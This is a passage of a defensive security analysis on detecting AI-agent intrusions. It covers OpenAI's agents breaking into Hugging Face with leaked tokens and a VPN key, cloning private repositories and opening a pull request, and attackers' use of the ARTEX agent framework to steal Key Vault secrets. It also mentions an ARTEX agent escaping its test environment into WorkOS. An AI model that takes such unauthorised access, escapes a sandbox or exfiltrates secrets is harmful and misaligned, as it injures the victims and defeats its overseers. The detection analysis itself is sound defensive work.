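The alerts both companies describe came from servers, networks and cloud accounts. Anzenna mentions analysis of running programs and Hugging Face's SIEM. OpenAI's three alerts were for a network scan, a failed server and unusual API calls. Neither company credits an alert from a code-hosting audit log.

Elastic later matched the stages of the attack to detection rules that it already sold. These include rules for a data-processing program that suddenly starts a command line, and for a program that collects passwords from its environment. Another 22 cover AWS and Kubernetes, which Hugging Face used to run programs across its clusters. Some of the 22 use ideas familiar from GitHub's log. Five name an unusual or suspicious user agent in their titles, and two look for a rare or new network operator.

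Elastic, the vendor, made this claim after the attack, based on public descriptions of it. Elastic did not run the rules on Hugging Face's records. It replayed the attack with mock data through its own language-model triage, which shows how the product groups alerts but not whether it would have caught the agents. Elastic says it does not claim complete coverage.

The list has no rules for code-hosting audit logs, although Elastic publishes several such rules and notes that the agents moved into source control. A company that enabled every rule on the list could still have missed the download of its code.

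### The exposed tokens and the four private repositories

The agents began with credentials that other people had leaked. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The tokens belonged to Hugging Face users, and all of them allowed changes to repositories. With these tokens, the agents could act as those users on the service but could not access the company's own source code.

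Hugging Face is itself a hosting service, so its upload records could also have been a source of alerts. A threat-intelligence company wrote in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* that its monitoring had found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The company catalogued 544 objects, uploaded over eight and a half hours on the night of 11 July, about one a minute. If the agents used leaked tokens for these uploads, the token owners' accounts would have been much busier than usual.

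The agents accessed the private code with a key they had found inside Hugging Face's production systems. They also found a key for its VPN, the private network through which employees connect. At 22:59 on 12 July, they joined the VPN and listed the repositories they could reach. Within two hours, they had copied source code from `moon-bot`, `moon-landing`, `workloads` and `xetcas`.

Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July names the log, user agent, token type or network address that revealed the downloads. The summary of the 27 July timeline mentions only that the agents moved into the company's source-control systems. OpenAI may have learned of the downloads from its agents' records rather than from an audit log.

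OpenAI does not name the code-hosting service either. It calls the repositories "App-accessible", which suggests that the key belonged to an application. On GitHub, a client uses such a key to request installation tokens. If the service was GitHub and each download was a clone, the checks from earlier examples would have worked as follows.

| Check | Would it have raised an alert? |
|---|---|
| New network for the app | Probably not, because the agents connected through the company's VPN |
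| New user agent for the app | Only if the app normally used a different client |
| More than five private repositories in 30 minutes | No, because there were four |
| 25 clones by one account in about nine minutes | Almost certainly not |
| A repository the app had not cloned in 30 days | Yes, if the app did not normally clone all four |

The VPN is the most awkward detail for a security team, because clones through the company's own VPN do not come from a new network. The ranking suggested earlier for Harrow Freight would therefore not treat them as urgent. For apps that can read valuable code, it would be safer to treat a first clone of a repository as urgent wherever the request comes from.

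The agents' next step would have been easier to catch. On 13 July, they changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered a workflow that contacted an outside address. Somebody closed the pull request and deleted the branch before the change reached the main code. A workflow may run on the code-hosting company's machines, where the victim has no sensors, but GitHub's audit log would still record the push, the pull request, the workflow run and the app that caused them. If the app had previously only read code, a single `pull_request.create` event under its name would justify an immediate call.

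An audit log could also have shown whether the agents copied any other repositories with the same key, which server records cannot establish. The agents' recovered logs show no fifth download, but they are incomplete, so this is weak evidence that none took place. A complete list of clones by that app would be much stronger evidence, although it would miss code that the agents took from somewhere else. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained the full history of `moon-bot` four minutes after the first downloads, during a large theft from Hugging Face's cloud storage, and it is unclear whether that copy came from the code-hosting service at all.

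On GitHub, the clone events from 00:50 on 13 July would have expired on 20 July, the day OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI published the names of the four repositories on 26 August, by which time only a company that had saved or streamed its log could have checked the events.

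## The ARTEX intrusion, and whether a log can tell an agent from a script

OpenAI had its agents' records, so it could confirm that AI agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. The victim of an unknown attacker usually has only logs. In November 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion in which an AI agent found an application's password on public GitHub and used it to sign in to a company's Microsoft systems. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying secrets.

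Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework, to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system, normally with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026. The developer withdrew it in October after attackers had used it, but by then it had more than 12,000 forks, or copies on GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

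An ARTEX operator types a goal in ordinary language. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* explains that one agent divides the goal into milestones and a planning agent hands out short tasks. Worker agents carry these out in a real command line and record what they find, and the planner plans again after each new finding. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI said in an alert of 13 November that attackers mostly chose Chinese models.

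Whether ARTEX itself carried out the five-minute intrusion is less certain. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by an employee of the security company GitGuardian, describes the intrusion as part of an ARTEX campaign. According to Cybersecurity360, Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. Microsoft's summary of its report is compatible with both accounts, because it links ARTEX to the GitHub searches but mentions only "agents" in what followed.

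### The five minutes, log by log

The leaked password was a client secret, which an application uses to sign in to Microsoft Entra ID, a login service for companies. The application's account there is called a service principal. Once signed in, the agent read from Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys.

| Step | Time | Log that could record it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts searching public GitHub | Start | GitHub's internal records, and perhaps nothing the victim can see |
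| It finds the client secret | Within five minutes | The same |
| It signs in as the application | Within five minutes | Entra ID's sign-in log |
| It sends Key Vault requests with the wrong API version, and they fail | Exact time unknown | Key Vault's log |
| It corrects the version, and the requests succeed | About 28 seconds after the failures | Key Vault's log |
| It begins copying data | Five minutes after the start | Key Vault's log |

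Entra ID lists applications' sign-ins separately from people's, so an analyst who searches only people's sign-ins would miss this one. Key Vault's detailed log exists only if the company has turned it on. With both logs, the analyst can use the application's ID to connect the sign-in to the vault requests, much as Priya connected GitHub's log to AWS's.

The victim's GitHub audit log may contain nothing about the search. Anyone can clone a public repository without logging in, so GitHub may have no account to link to the clone. GitHub's code search also displays matching lines, so an agent might copy a secret from the results without opening the repository.

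The repository may not belong to the victim, because developers sometimes put an employer's credentials in personal projects. GitGuardian says it has warned roughly 6 million developers of such leaks. The employer's audit log would not show who read the credentials in those projects.

If the agent cloned one of the company's public repositories while logged in, the log might contain a single `git.clone` event like any other visitor's, and Datadog's searches for private data would exclude it. The application's sign-in is therefore probably the first event the victim could notice, and by then part of the five minutes has passed. Microsoft owns GitHub, so its researchers may have had records of the search that no customer would have.

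### The request corrected after 28 seconds

Key Vault's log can show both the mistake and the correction. A sample record from the security company Sekoia includes the client's name for itself, the requested address with its API version, and a status code of 400, which means "bad request". Two invented records with the same fields might look like this:

| Time | `requestUri` ends with | `clientInfo` | `httpStatusCode` |
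|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04:31 | `/secrets/db-password?api-version=2.0` | `python-requests/2.32.3` | 400 |
| 10:04:59 | `/secrets/db-password?api-version=7.4` | `python-requests/2.32.3` | 200 |

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports that Microsoft described failed requests followed by altered, successful ones as compatible with adaptive problem-solving, and as indications of how the agents behaved. This caution is appropriate, because a 28-second gap between a failed request and a successful one does not identify an agent. A person could read the error, change the version and try again in that time. A script with a list of versions to try would normally need less than a second, although its author could have added a delay.

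The mistake is better evidence against a script. Someone who writes a script to steal secrets from Key Vault has probably tested it and would have noticed the wrong version. The error suggests a person or a language model composed the request on the spot. The speed of the sequence favours a model over a person, since few people could search GitHub, find a working secret, sign in and reach the vault in five minutes. But a person who used scripts for the routine steps might manage it, so the timings make an agent likely without proving it.

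### Six possible signs of an agent

The table compares how other clients would normally behave. An intruder's agent would resemble the approved one in most respects, because both may run on the same models and tools.

| Sign | Fixed script | Skilled person | Approved coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses between actions | Very short or regular | Irregular, with long breaks | Often several seconds, with sudden bursts |
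| Retries after errors | The same request, or the next on a list | Changes what seems wrong | Changes what seems wrong, usually faster |
| Changes of approach | Only those its author planned | Common | Common when something blocks it |
| Breadth | Many requests of a few kinds | Fewer requests, more selective | Many kinds, mostly related to its task |
| Working hours | Any | Limited, unless people take turns | Any |
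| User agent | A library's name or one its author chose | A browser, Git or another tool | Git, a library or the agent's own name |

Pauses between requests are a weak sign of an agent. A model takes time to produce each command, but one command can start a loop that sends hundreds of requests as fast as a script would. ARTEX can also run several workers at once, so one may send requests while another waits for its model. An ARTEX user called Storm-0940 caused up to 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute in a password-guessing attack on Microsoft 365, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). An analyst who saw only those failures would have no reason to suspect an agent.

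Varied retries help separate agents from simple scripts, but not from people or approved agents. An approved coding agent that uses the wrong API version in its normal work will correct it in the same way. The 28-second figure comes from one case, which is not enough to set a threshold.

A change of approach suggests that someone or something is interpreting results, but this may be a person directing automated tools. Microsoft (2026) described an intruder who used a custom Python script to search a company's directory, then tried to add credentials to a service principal and failed because they lacked permission. The script sent its requests automatically, while the intruder could choose the next step. People can also direct agents. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that a person directed ARTEX at key points in a campaign against more than 200 organisations. In such cases the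 log entries come from both an agent and a person, so asking which of the two was responsible is the wrong question.

An analyst can measure breadth better by counting the kinds of request than by counting the total. If a script sends 300 requests to two API routes and an agent sends 300 to forty, the variety of routes distinguishes the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that agentic attack tools interact with almost everything they find. But an approved agent with a vague task, such as "review our security", could make equally varied requests.

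Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a case that Cloudflare, an internet services company, linked to ARTEX and related tools. An intruder used one stolen token to request about 400 database copies in an hour. That is a good reason for an alert, but the intruder repeated one kind of request rather than making many kinds, and a script with a short loop could do the same.

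Activity at all hours takes days to observe, so it could not help detect a five-minute intrusion. Even over a month, it mainly distinguishes software from a person working alone.

Microsoft says that ARTEX sometimes reveals distinctive traits of its built-in tools, but that attackers vary their user agents and IP addresses. Cybersecurity360 lists Git, Python, `curl` (a common program for sending web requests) and a Chromium browser among the tools in ARTEX's standard installation. The log may therefore show only the name of an ordinary program, as it often does for approved coding agents.

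Microsoft, Google and the National Cyber Security Centre describe how agents behaved in real attacks. To judge whether a sign points to an agent, an analyst also needs to know how often scripts and people show it. That requires giving all three the same task and counting how often the sign appears. A company could get rough figures by giving an agent, a script and a human tester separate test tokens for the same set of repositories.

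With such figures, the analyst could combine signs. As an invented example, suppose that agents carried out 20 of 100 intrusions, people 30 and scripts 50. A corrected retry appears in 60% of the agents' intrusions, 30% of the people's and 10% of the scripts'. Six hours of unbroken activity appears in 80% of the agents' intrusions, 5% of the people's and 90% of the scripts'. The table is based on the assumption that the two signs are independent within each group.

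| Intrusions that show | Agents | People | Scripts | Share by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20% |
| A corrected retry | 12 | 9 | 5 | 46% |
| A corrected retry and no break | 9.6 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 66% |

The retry rules out most scripts and the missing break rules out most people, so the two signs together identify an agent better than either does alone. In the five-minute case, only the retry is available, and with these figures the odds are slightly against an agent. The calculation also covers only intrusions, so it leaves out the company's own agents, which would show both signs every day.

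A log can make it more or less likely that an agent was responsible, but can rarely prove it alone. The signs are still useful for noticing an intrusion, whoever is behind it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google says current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and expects them to become stealthier. Noisy activity can also go unnoticed. When a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and entered a sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for developers, WorkOS admitted that it had been slow to detect the unauthorised requests.

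### Proof from the attacker's side

Amazon obtained much stronger evidence of agents from decoys, which are fake servers that attackers mistake for real ones. Some of them imitated services that pass requests to language models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that ARTEX agents sent the decoys requests containing their own working memory, including instructions from their operators. A fixed script has no such memory. Amazon could not verify everything the agents had recorded, so some of the thefts they described may not have taken place.

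Google found similar evidence on an attacker's exposed server, which held a framework called `exploit_agent` with connections to several language models. An analyst without such evidence should write "automated, possibly an AI agent".

### Eight planted credentials out of nine

GitGuardian tested how well an ARTEX agent finds secrets once it has access to a repository. It hid nine credentials in the settings files, old commits and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository, and used a build of ARTEX without a dedicated secret scanner. Some prompts asked for exposed secrets, while others asked only for a security assessment.

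In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials. One of the eight was an AWS key that the researchers had deleted in the next commit, and the agent recovered it from the history. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test shows only that it could find them.

GitGuardian sells secret detection and has an interest in making leaks look dangerous. Its article omits the number of runs and how often the agent declined to investigate, and the result excludes the runs in which it declined. One simulated repository also provides little evidence of how an agent would perform across thousands of real ones. The main finding is still easy to believe, because the agent used Git and `grep`, a standard text-search program, and a simple script can search old commits with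 the same tools.

The test also shows why GitHub's log is a poor source of evidence about how an agent behaves. The agent can clone a repository once and then search every branch on its own machine. GitHub would record the clone, but not the pauses, retries and changes of approach during the search. Key Vault has to answer each request separately, so its log shows much more of the client's behaviour.

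### Which responses are fast enough

Log delivery, scheduled searches and people can all delay an alert, but a learning period of seven or 14 days does not if it ended before the intrusion. Suppose a suspicious log entry takes two minutes to reach Harrow Freight's SIEM, and a rule that runs every five minutes finds it by minute seven. An analyst opens the alert at minute 17, reaches the application's owner and revokes the secret at minute 32. The next table compares these invented times with three reported cases, on the generous assumption that the first suspicious entry appears as soon as the attack begins.

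| Case | Time the attacker needed | Automatic revocation at minute 7 | Analyst at minute 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of GitHub to Key Vault data | 5 minutes | Too late for the first secrets | Too late |
| Compromised account to deep system access, reported by Google | 15 minutes | In time | Too late |
| First targeting to privileged access, in the FBI's alert | Under 3 hours | In time | Probably in time |

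Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* traces the FBI's figure to Microsoft's data, so the figure does not independently confirm Microsoft's findings. The five minutes also come from a single case, which does not show that analysts are always too slow. Even so, a company cannot rely on analysts to protect the first secrets in a vault.

The victim may have had much longer than five minutes to act. The five minutes begin when the agent started searching, and the secret may have been public for years by then. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. If the secret was already public, the victim could have stopped the intrusion by revoking it a day before the search, without fast detection.

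The safest response to automate is therefore revoking a working secret as soon as a scanner finds it in public code. GitHub scans public repositories for free and raises an alert, but a person or program still has to revoke the secret. Finding a working secret in public code is a much more reliable trigger than strange behaviour, because the secret needs replacing even if nobody has used it. GitGuardian notes that revocation can break applications that depend on the secret, so a company needs a list of those applications beforehand.

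Revoking a credential whenever a first-seen rule fires would be riskier. Even the strictest rule in the earlier invented example was wrong in 62% of its alerts, so automatic revocation would interrupt employees' work more often than it would stop a thief. A decoy credential is a better trigger. If Harrow Freight plants a fake application secret that no program needs, any attempt to sign in with it justifies immediately blocking the address it came from. A thief who finds the real secret first would not trigger the block.

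Other controls don't depend on logs. If an application can sign in only from approved networks, Entra ID refuses a thief's request from elsewhere. A limit of ten database copies an hour would have stopped about 390 of the 400 requests in Cloudflare's case. Microsoft also recommends managed identities, which let applications on its cloud sign in without developers having to store a secret in code.

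Revoking a client secret prevents new sign-ins, but an access token that Entra ID has already issued usually works for about another hour. An automatic response should also remove the application's access to the vault. People can then use the sign-in log to work out which secrets the intruder read, and replace them. The FBI advises victims to save this log before revoking credentials, if doing so does not delay containment. A company that already streams its logs has a saved copy and can revoke credentials at once.
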